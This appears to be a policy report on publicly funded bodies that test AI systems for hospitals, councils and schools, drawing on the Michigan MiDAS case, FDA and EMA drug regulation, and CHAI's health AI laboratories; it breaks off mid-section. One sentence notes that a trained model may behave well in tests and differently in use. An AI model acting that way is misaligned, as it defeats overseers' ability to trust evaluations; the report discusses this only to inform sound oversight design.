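# Publicly funded AI testing bodies for institutions that cannot test AI systems themselves

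## Why many institutions cannot test the AI they use, and what a shared body would do

A publicly funded AI testing body tests AI systems on behalf of the institutions that use them, and the state pays some or all of the cost. Hospitals, schools, local councils, courts and small government agencies buy AI systems to read scans, mark essays, sort applications and flag suspected fraud, but few of them can check whether a system does what its seller describes. Under the proposal, one body would run the tests, using staff and powers that no single buyer has, and many institutions would use the results. The usual comparison is with medicines, where a hospital pharmacy does not repeat the clinical trials of every drug it stocks.

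In this report, the developer is the organization that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the institution that uses a system somebody else built. An evaluation is a test of what a system does under stated conditions, such as how often a fraud detector flags honest claims in a fixed set of past cases. An audit is a broader examination of a system or its developer by an outside party, against stated criteria, and may include evaluations. Cen and Alur (2024) count risk assessment before release, ongoing monitoring and compliance testing as forms of auditing. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a system is released or used. Post-deployment monitoring means testing the system and recording incidents while people rely on it.

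### What a deployer lacks

Skilled testers are scarce, and AI companies employ many of them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, concluded in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind the technology. The AI developer Anthropic had told the agency that talent was mostly inside private labs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) still describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the companies whose models need testing. For a system already in use, they envision a team that combines adversarial testing (trying to make the system fail), data science, interviewing and knowledge of the relevant field. Even if a county benefits office recruited such a team, it would struggle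 to keep it busy, because it might buy only one or two systems a year.

Many institutions also lack suitable test data. They hold plenty of records, but they keep them to run a service, and a test often needs other information. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, drew on about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies over five years. Of these records, 24% lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% the country of origin, and none covered individual qualifications, skills or work experience. An auditor can use the records that include gender to compare how often men and women reached the shortlist, but cannot tell whether a rejected woman was as well qualified as the man who got the interview. NTIA notes more generally that a check for unlawful discrimination may require test data "that many entities will not have".

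Institutions also often lack information that only the developer has. Kalkar and colleagues divide the evidence for an evaluation into upstream information from the developer and downstream information from the deployer. Upstream information includes technical documentation, training data and design methods, records of versions and configurations, error rates from testing before release, and the safeguards around the model. Downstream information includes operating logs, complaints and incident reports, and evidence of how staff work with the system and when they overrule it. A council may notice that a benefits tool began rejecting more applicants in March without knowing that the supplier changed the model in February, and the supplier may never hear of the complaints. Kalkar and colleagues add that deployers rarely obtain the upstream information, and that often nobody collects the downstream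 information.

How much this matters depends on the test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how well an audit performs as the auditor gets more access to the model, more data and more computing power, separately and together. The three were partly interchangeable. For some tasks, an auditor who sees only a system's outputs can do as well as one with deeper access, given enough data and computing power. A well-equipped outside laboratory can therefore make up for limited access on those tasks, but a school district short of all three cannot. The evidence is still narrow, because the study's largest models had 72 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and were tested on only one audit objective, with benchmark data.

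Small buyers also lack the bargaining power to demand what they need when they sign a contract. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that public bodies use procurement contracts that guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. But a school that is one of a supplier's thousand customers will usually sign the standard terms.

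Some of the fullest disclosures have come through the courts. *Access Denied* (2025) recounts how Koulish and Evans, who audited US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's risk classification tool in 2021, used individual-level records obtained through court orders. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes litigation in Idaho over the tool that the state used to calculate participants' benefit budgets. The case brought out the training data, the weight on each variable and each participant's inputs and outputs. The court found the tool constitutionally deficient and ordered a redesign with regular accuracy testing. Such litigation produces the information only after people have suffered losses serious enough to sue over.

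### Michigan's unemployment agency

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency shows how dependence on a supplier affects an audit. In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud in benefit claims automatically. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud determinations and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to *Barriers to Evidence*. The news outlet Bridge Michigan reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to pay money back. A class action ended in a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 claimants.

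Escher, Banovic and Green's *Algorithm Auditing Policies Rest on Flawed Assumptions About Public Sector Systems* (2026), as retold by Kalkar and colleagues, reports that the agency relied on developers from an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to handle data requests. When the Office of the Auditor General requested data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, and the audits suffered. The agency did not dispute the state auditor's authority, but the auditor was still limited by what the agency could get out of its own system.

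The agency gives a different account. In a January 2023 statement, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context*, it said that it had worked cooperatively with the auditors for 19 months to provide the information they needed. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can be willing to hand over data but unable to extract it. The agency's reply to a further audit that December, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), acknowledges "vendor dependence" as a reason for slow changes to the system and describes technical failures outside its staff's oversight.

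One of the faults described in that reply shows why a test at purchase would not have been enough. While adapting the software for pandemic benefits in spring 2020, a system developer introduced a sequencing error. From April 5 to May 19, a person could file a claim, certify it and receive a first payment on the same day, before the fraud-screening program had checked it. Besides this error on the supplier's side, state auditors also found, as Bridge Michigan reports, that the agency's previous leadership had removed fraud controls to get money out faster. Only somebody monitoring the live system, with both the change records and the payment data, could have caught the sequencing error in its first week.

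Michigan has since given Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, and the agency expects the new system to let it "easily access data". Whether outside auditors will have equally easy access depends on the contract. Another state department now uses AI-assisted case reading on applications for food aid. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes how reporters asked the department which programs it used, when it had introduced them and with what safeguards, and waited two days for a first answer. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told the outlet that agencies too often roll such systems out "without adequate testing".

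### What pooling saves, and what it cannot

The economic argument for a shared body is that a test result costs almost nothing to share once it has been produced. Individual buyers, however, test only when the benefit to themselves exceeds the full cost, so they may skip a test that would benefit all buyers together by many times its cost. Buyers also have a reason to wait if they expect someone else to test. Those that do test gain nothing by publishing their results, so the next careful buyer repeats the work.

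Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 institutions use the same AI system and a full test costs each of them $300,000. Testing separately, they would spend $150 million. If a central body instead ran one much more thorough test for $3 million, and each institution added a local check for $30,000, the total would be $3 million + 500 × $30,000 = $18 million. That is $36,000 per institution, a saving of 88%. Each institution that joins avoids $270,000 of testing, so twelve institutions would save enough to cover the central test.

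The $132 million difference slightly overstates the savings from pooling, because most of the 500 institutions would never have spent $300,000 on testing. If a reliable answer is worth $50,000 to each, none of them will test alone, and $25 million of value is lost. Pooled testing is worthwhile at $36,000 each, but it requires $18 million of new spending, which somebody has to fund.

The local checks account for $15 million of that $18 million, and no central body can do them once for everybody. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the stated version, uses, users and operating environment. It should not carry over automatically to another workflow, population or jurisdiction, because a system's performance and risks can change with each of them. A fraud detector that works well on one state's claims may do badly in a state with more seasonal workers. The local check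 has to establish whether the institution's records, staff and clients are similar enough to the conditions of the central test, and what happens where they are not.

The saving therefore depends heavily on what a local check costs, and on how many institutions each central result really reaches.

| Change to the illustration | Separate tests | Pooled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150m | $18m | 88% |
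| Local check costs $100,000 | $150m | $53m | 65% |
| Local check costs $200,000 | $150m | $103m | 31% |
| The 500 institutions run 10 different versions, each needing a central test | $150m | $45m | 70% |
| They run 30 different versions | $150m | $105m | 30% |
| Six new versions in a year, with central test and local checks repeated for each, against one separate test at purchase | $150m | $108m | 28% |

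The saving disappears if each local check costs $294,000. It also disappears once the institutions are using 45 different versions, because each central test then serves only about eleven institutions.

In the last row, with six versions a year, pooling would still save 88% if every institution would otherwise have run its own full test of each version, and it would save far more money in absolute terms. The realistic comparison is with an institution that tests only once, at purchase. Frequent retesting looks expensive by that comparison, but a single test provides little information about the system in use by December. Six versions a year is roughly the pace of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time; Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between the leading labs' releases at about two months. A supplier need not adopt each new model, and a small change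 may need only a partial retest, so the row is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

If a shared testing body only publishes central results, deployers still pay five-sixths of the total cost in the base case and have to do the part of the work they are least equipped for. Ready-made test protocols, shared software or visiting staff could reduce the local cost. Cutting $10,000 from each local check would save $5 million across 500 institutions, more than the whole central test costs. Pooling also concentrates error. Separate tests would produce some wrong answers too, but a flawed central test can mislead all 500 institutions at once. That is a reason to spend more on the central test than any one buyer would and to keep collecting incident reports afterwards.

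### Three design questions

The first question for a shared testing body is who pays, because institutions can read its published results without contributing. This makes voluntary subscriptions an unreliable source of money. Funding can also come from taxes, from user fees (charges that regulated companies pay towards the cost of a regulator's work), or from a pooled fund, in which a neutral body collects money from many payers and spends it so that no company chooses or pays its own auditor. Each source brings some risk of capture, in which an overseer's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it oversees or those who control it. The conflict of interest is plainest when companies pay their auditors directly, but a ministry also has one if it funds a laboratory and wants the AI rollout to go well.

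The second question is who does the testing. A government can employ the testers itself, contract with universities or hospitals, or rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that it licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The choice determines whether the government must compete with AI companies on salaries, and whether the testers understand the fields where the systems are used, such as benefit claims or radiology.

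The third is what the body can order. Approval regulation is at the strong end, where nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it. A weaker body might be able to demand documents and data or require a correction, and the weakest can only request material, test what it receives and publish its findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority make binding decisions in disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. Under their proposal, the deployer would also learn how the system performs in the deployer's own setting, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. A council officer with a contract to sign would then have a finding to act on, even if it is that nobody outside the company has been able to check the system.

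## Medicines regulators as the model

Medicines are the best-known case of approval regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and people who want a similar gate for AI usually call it an "FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, stress that such a regime combines the power to make a firm test its product with the power to block the product because of the results. Many rules grant only one of these powers. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers of some large models report test results to the government, but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them. The 2026 American debate on vetting models before release is partly about whether officials should have that power.

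### One drug, from first trial to pharmacy shelf

Suppose a company has found a molecule that lowers blood pressure in animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an application with the FDA containing the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

Human testing then has three phases. Phase I checks for toxic effects, usually in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take the drug to help the company choose a dose and look for early signs of benefit. Phase III, typically with 300 to 3,000 patients, compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the agency agree in advance on the endpoint, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Here it would probably be blood pressure, a surrogate endpoint used in place of strokes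 and heart attacks because a trial would need years to count them.

The company then sends the FDA its trial data, manufacturing records and proposed label wording. Physicians, statisticians and chemists at the agency review the file, and inspectors may visit the factory and the clinics that ran the trials. The agency also analyses the data itself, and its results sometimes contradict the company's conclusions, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry.

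If the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients concerned, the FDA approves the drug for that use. Otherwise it sends the company a list of the deficiencies, and the company can run more trials or give up. The FDA also approves the label, which states the condition the drug treats, the dose, the known risks and the patients who should not take it. A hospital pharmacist can work from the label without ever having seen the trial data.

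Once the drug is on sale, the company must report adverse events, and doctors may report them too. The FDA also searches electronic health records for patterns that link a drug to harm. It can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

In this account, the company designs, runs and pays for every trial, while the FDA sets the conditions and judges the results. An "FDA for AI" therefore need not be a state laboratory, and could leave testing to developers if it employed people who can tell a good test from a bad one. Buyers would also no longer have to wait for one another to test, because the seller would pay for testing once, before anybody buys, and recover the cost from all its customers. The drawback is that the party with the most to gain from a good result produces the evidence. Medicines regulators limit this conflict of interest by fixing the endpoint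 before the trial, asking for the underlying data and visiting the trial sites. An AI regulator that could do none of these things would have no better evidence than the developer's marketing.

### Budgets, staff and powers

The FDA also regulates food, tobacco and medical devices, so its total budget overstates what drug review costs. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the whole agency $7.069 billion, including $3.641 billion from user fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fee income has grown by 32% since 2021, while taxpayer funding has grown by 4%. The agency had 20,593 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal 2025, and user fees fund about 70% of its human drugs program (FDA, 2026).

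Fees pay for an even larger share of prescription drug review. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives a total cost of $1.759 billion, 77% of it paid from fees, and 5,153 staff-years. Companies submitted the equivalent of about 119 full applications that year, so the program cost roughly $15 million per application. Besides the review of applications, that sum covers oversight of trials, reviews of changes to approved drugs and some safety monitoring, but not the trials themselves.

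The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does a similar job with far fewer employees of its own, roughly 900. Its 2024 budget was a little under €500 million, about nine-tenths of it from fees. Experts at the national medicines agencies do most of the scientific assessment, and the EMA pays those agencies from its fee income. A committee with members from every EU country has up to 210 days to give an opinion on a medicine, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. This model may be more practical for AI, because a small central office could buy expertise from bodies that already know welfare benefits, schooling or radiology.

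| Power | FDA | EMA and European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new drug | The agency decides | The EMA advises and the Commission decides |
| Inspect | FDA inspectors visit factories and trial sites at home and abroad | National inspectors carry out visits that the EMA coordinates |
| Demand further studies | The agency can require them after approval | The Commission can make them a condition of authorization |
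| Withdraw a drug | The agency can revoke approval, though companies often withdraw first | The Commission can suspend or revoke on the EMA's advice |

These powers are strongest before a drug goes on sale. A company earns nothing from a drug until it is approved, so it has a strong reason to cooperate until then and less reason to hurry afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies and had submitted another eight for review. An AI regulator that approves systems quickly on the promise of later evidence should expect similar delays unless its approvals expire.

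### The bargain over fees and deadlines

Until 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews. Companies and patient groups, notably AIDS activists, complained that decisions took years. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire reviewers and meet review deadlines. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new molecules within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six, counting from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses a deadline, but the agency is under pressure to meet them because Congress and the industry review its record when the law comes up for renewal every five years.

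In fiscal 2025, the FDA charged $4.3 million for a drug application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The annual charges are meant to bring in 80% of the fee revenue. The FDA pools the money, much as the pooled funds proposed for AI auditors would, so no company pays for its own reviewers. A formula sets the yearly total, so approving one more drug mostly spreads the same sum over more products. The law also stops Congress from replacing tax funding entirely with fees. In 2025 the agency had to spend at least $288 million of tax money on drug review before it could use the fees, and it spent $399 million.

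The design removes the most direct incentive to approve drugs, but industry still takes part in negotiations over the agency's money and procedures. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly present its budgets to the companies it reviews. For the current negotiations, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, several of them on finance, and three with patients, consumers and other outsiders. The difference shows that industry has more staff to attend meetings than the other groups do, but it does not measure influence over any single drug, and many of the industry sessions dealt with technical matters such as factory inspections.

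The present law expires on September 30, 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published its proposed agreement with the industry for the following five years, and it must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), the agreement would cut the program's base revenue by about $48 million, reserve money to bring staffing back to its 2025 level, and halve the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial in the United States. It would also limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the agency could also extend a review deadline once at its own discretion. If Congress failed to renew the law in time, the agency would lose the right to collect the fees. Its available reserves at the end of fiscal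 2025 would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks.

Company fees have not protected the FDA's staff. The drug center shrank by 19%, from 6,044 employees in October 2024 to 4,888 at the end of December 2025, according to the hiring tables in the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation*. The center for vaccines and other biological products shrank by 18%. Layoffs and departures under the Trump administration caused most of this, even though companies kept paying and the unspent balance of drug fees grew by $117 million in fiscal 2025. The administration had also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget to $6.8 billion, with AI tools and merged offices to make up for the lost resources (Mezher 2025, *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition*). Congress approved more than that. By November 2026 the agency still had over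 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

The effect on reviews is harder to see. FDA leaders told Congress in 2025 that the work was on schedule, but BioPharma Dive found a handful of companies with unexpected delays, and the agency had cited "resource constraints" to one of them. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, by the consultancy The FDA Group, cites an Endpoints News analysis which found that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs approved that year. This is only partly reassuring, because more than half of the drug center's staff losses in fiscal 2025 came between July and September, after many of those drugs had been through most of their review. The analysis also counts only approvals, and meeting a deadline does not show how carefully reviewers read the file.

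### Whether deadlines change decisions

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied that last problem with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after the 1992 law, the FDA's approvals of new drugs bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting the safety problems that emerged once patients were taking the drugs.

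The late approvals did worse on every measure. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Their odds of getting a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The odds that the manufacturer would drop at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength, were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). The intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so on these figures alone the true effect on withdrawals could be slight or enormous.

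FDA staff wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, that the data contained errors and that, after correcting them, they no longer found a statistically significant association. The sample included so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change whether the association is significant. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected the dataset, repeated the analysis and reported that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems.

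Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers would otherwise debate doubtful points and how to warn doctors about them. Alternatively, drugs still under review as a deadline approaches may be riskier to begin with, because difficult files take longer. No regulator assigns deadlines at random, so this explanation can't be fully ruled out.

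*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Cohen, Gurun and Li, examines approvals around dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals around the world rise in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in those rushes later show more serious side effects, including deaths. The pattern suggests that rushed reviews cause some of the harm, whoever pays the reviewers. An AI regulator funded entirely by taxes would face the same risk if it promised to answer in 60 days. None of these studies isolates the effect of the fees, so the concern that regulators favour the companies that pay them rests mostly on the negotiations described above.

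Faster review also has benefits, and the one attempt to weigh them against the harms found that the benefits were larger. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The result depends on converting economic gains into years of life, and withdrawals reflect only the worst safety failures. Still, because patients also die waiting for drugs, the deadline studies do not show that slow review is safe.

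### The case for making developers produce the evidence

The best argument for applying this model to AI is that it would make developers find out how their products work. A report by the AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who points out that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. AI developers have no comparable reason to investigate their own products or publish what they find. Fines do not give them one, because a large technology company can treat fines as a running cost, which no company can do with a ban on sales. In the same report, the institute criticizes AI policy for dwelling on harm and neglecting whether systems work at all. A county that buys software to flag fraud needs to know both whether it works and whether it could cause harm.

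Approval also gives a regulator influence over companies' future conduct. Drug companies depend on a stream of new products, as Carpenter and Ezell note, so even a profitable firm has reason to behave well when the same agency will judge its next product. AI developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new molecules, so an AI regulator would probably have more of this influence than a medicines regulator does.

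The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices, which resemble software more than drugs do. It recommends compulsory approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, with the burden of proof on the developer. High-risk uses would need a second approval. Outside auditors would examine the model, and developers above a certain size might pay part of the regulator's costs. The institute wants funding on the scale of other safety regulators, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has £140 million in funding and over 1,000 staff.

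The AI Now Institute, by contrast, finds that FDA-style review fits best where a product is put to a particular use, since nobody can list every harm of a general model in advance. For base models, it asks at least for documentation, including of the training data. This approach would be more useful to a council. Approval of a general model would not show its housing officers whether the tool built on it ranks applicants sensibly, while approval of the tool might. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that a fault in one foundation model can spread through thousands of products, and that reviewing each product separately would catch it late and repeatedly. Both arguments hold, but a system for approving foundation models would be much harder to build.

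### Where AI differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug approval works because regulators can identify the product and its maker, verify that tests took place, measure known kinds of harm with established methods, and find people who try to sell without permission. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly or not yet. They see the largest obstacles in enforcing tests and restrictions, and in the lack of accepted warning signs for catastrophic harm. They do not call approval impossible. American drug approval also developed in stages, with no veto over ordinary medicines in 1906, a safety review added in 1938 after a poisonous elixir had killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness required only in 1962. Their objections concern frontier models and need to be reassessed for the narrower systems that public institutions buy.

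A drug is chemically the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, but each organisation that handles an AI system can change it. The developer retrains the model, another company wraps software around it, and the deployer adds its own instructions and records. These changes make it unclear what counts as a new product, and whether an incident in one hospital is relevant to another. For a benefits tool, a regulator could define the product as the whole system, in a stated version and for a stated use, and require notice of any change. Buyers would have to wait for some improvements. This approach would not work for a foundation model because there are too many combinations of system, version and use.

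Finding an endpoint also gets harder as the system gets more general. For a fraud detector, the regulator and the developer could agree to measure how many flagged claims investigators confirm and how much known fraud the system misses. A trial like this on past claims would very likely have exposed the failures of Michigan's MiDAS. An endpoint for essay marking is harder to choose because experienced teachers disagree about the right mark. General-purpose models are harder still because their makers seldom claim anything specific enough to test. Toxicologists have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, but a regulator cannot put a probability on a kind of harm that nobody has observed. Training may also produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently in use, a problem with no counterpart in chemistry.

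Drug-style reviews would also be too slow for the pace of AI updates. A standard drug review takes about a year from submission. At the leading AI laboratories' pace, half a dozen newer models would be out before the regulator had ruled on the first. Medical device law offers a partial answer. Since 2022, American manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes together with the device, then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan can cover retraining software that reads medical scans on more images, but it cannot sensibly cover replacing the underlying model with one that nobody has built yet. The regulator would therefore still need a fast route for major changes, with the risks described in the deadline studies.

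Medicine also has to deal with something like general use, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions not on its label. But doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose their licenses, and insurers can refuse to pay. The AI Now Institute calls these doctors and insurers a second line of defense and finds little like it for AI. A clerk whose office bought a chatbot to draft letters can start using it to judge claims, and no professional body will discipline him. The person whose claim is judged usually cannot refuse the system the way a patient can refuse a drug, and may not know it exists. Approving an AI system only for certain uses would therefore require a rule that holds deployers to those uses, and someone to check that they comply.

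The most important difference between medicines and the largest AI models is that a model may be impossible to recall. A company can withhold a drug that fails in trials, and can collect unsold packets of one that turns out to be harmful. But once a developer has published a model's files, or a thief has taken them, anyone who has them can make copies, and no regulator can get them back. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to begin before training, a power that medicines regulators do not need. Recall is less of a problem when the concern is use by public institutions, because a regulator can order every hospital and council to stop using a system however many copies exist, and a supplier that runs the system on its own computers can switch it off.

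These differences leave a reasonable case for approving narrow systems that help make decisions about people's money, schooling or treatment, and a much weaker one for approving general models in the same way. Approving only narrow systems would cover much of what schools and councils buy, but not the general chatbots their staff already use.

### Delay, cost and the advantage of size

Critics say that approval requirements keep good products off the market along with bad ones, and that only large companies can afford to meet them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now report quotes, say an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation". The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom a better AI tool for reading scans would have saved. Supporters of approval largely concede that it favors large companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute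 lists the high cost of compliance among the model's limitations, and AI Now describes the FDA as an example of regulation that hinders competition.

Lowering fees for small firms, the usual reply, helps less than it seems to. In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged no fee for about 43% of application equivalents, mostly because they concerned rare diseases or came from small businesses with a first product. But Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval is the experiments that come before the decision, so a firm that cannot pay for trials gains little from a free review. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help with compliance. A publicly funded laboratory could go further and run the tests for such firms at the state's expense, which the FDA does not do for drugs.

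The harm a delay does depends on the product and on what people use in the meantime. When a drug for an otherwise untreatable cancer is delayed by a year, people die who could have been saved. Delaying Michigan's fraud detector by a year would have cost the state any money the system was really saving, but it might have spared tens of thousands of people a false accusation. A regulator could therefore move faster where a system offers help that people can refuse, and more slowly where it takes something away from them.

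A public testing body will find the market-structure problem harder to fix. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because an industry has few enough firms for an agency to watch. If they are right, approval rules would be hardest to enforce in a market with many small AI developers, and easier enforcement would leave schools and councils with fewer suppliers to choose from.

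## Shared testing laboratories for hospitals

Most American hospitals now use AI, but many have never tested it on their own patients. The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which asks about predictive models, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating overnight or missing an appointment. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others.

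Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Among these hospitals, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% the year before. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models, the totals were 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

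These averages don't show the wide gap between hospitals in a larger system and independent hospitals. The gap is narrower, but still large, for critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Users that check accuracy | Users that check for bias | Users that monitor after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
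| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Among hospitals using predictive models, the share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems from 2023 to 2024, but fell from 44% to 41% at independent hospitals. Nong's team found that hospitals with higher margins tested more often, and so did hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing need the same skills. Small hospitals mostly take what their software supplier offers. Among critical access hospitals with predictive models, 90% get at least some from the company that runs their electronic health records. Nong warns that such products may suit a patient population very different from the hospital's own.

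All of this is self-reported, usually by the person in charge of hospital IT, and only about half of the hospitals answered. The survey also had no question about what a check involved. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told a conference in October 2024 that AI needs to be validated where it will be used, and that he knew of no American health system able to do this (Southwick (2024), in *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything*). Califf's claim was too broad, since several university hospitals have published good validation studies. But his remark and the survey could both be roughly right if many of the reported checks were brief.

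Hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which is harder to check. A sepsis prediction proves right or wrong within days, but somebody has to compare a generated consultation note with what the doctor and the patient said. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, most often to write up consultation notes. Critical access hospitals were not significantly slower to adopt it than similar hospitals elsewhere. The study does not cover testing.

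### The plan for a national network

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that laboratories around the country should test health AI systems for everybody. CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Its leaders pointed out in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and track its effects in use. They wanted government and industry to fill this gap together, with reports on how each model performed over time and across different groups of patients and hospitals.

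Large medical centres would do the testing. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford as intended hosts. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread widely enough to reflect the country's geography and population. Each would build its test sets from real patient data, following FDA guidance. Hospitals would see the results on a "model card", which CHAI (2024) likened to the ingredient and nutrition label on food. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI promised to make the results public, so a rural hospital could have looked up a sepsis alarm's results for free before buying it.

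The Biden administration liked the idea partly because the FDA could not do the work alone. Califf said the agency would probably have to be two to three times larger to monitor everything in AI. Even doubling it would mean hiring about 20,000 more people. He made the estimate on stage with no costing behind it, but he repeated the point in a radio interview the next month, saying of the field that "we couldn't possibly hire enough people" (WGLT (2024)). He was most concerned about the period after a product goes on sale, when its performance can improve or worsen over time.

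The proposal did not settle who would pay. In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss the laboratories. A February 2026 Fierce Healthcare investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, reports that attendees were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay for validation and how poorer hospitals would get the results.

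### From laboratories to vendors

CHAI announced in March 2024 that it would help set up laboratories by the end of that summer. In October Anderson told reporters that two would be running by the end of the year. The first certified tester appeared only in mid-2025, and by then CHAI had replaced the term "laboratory" with "assurance resource provider".

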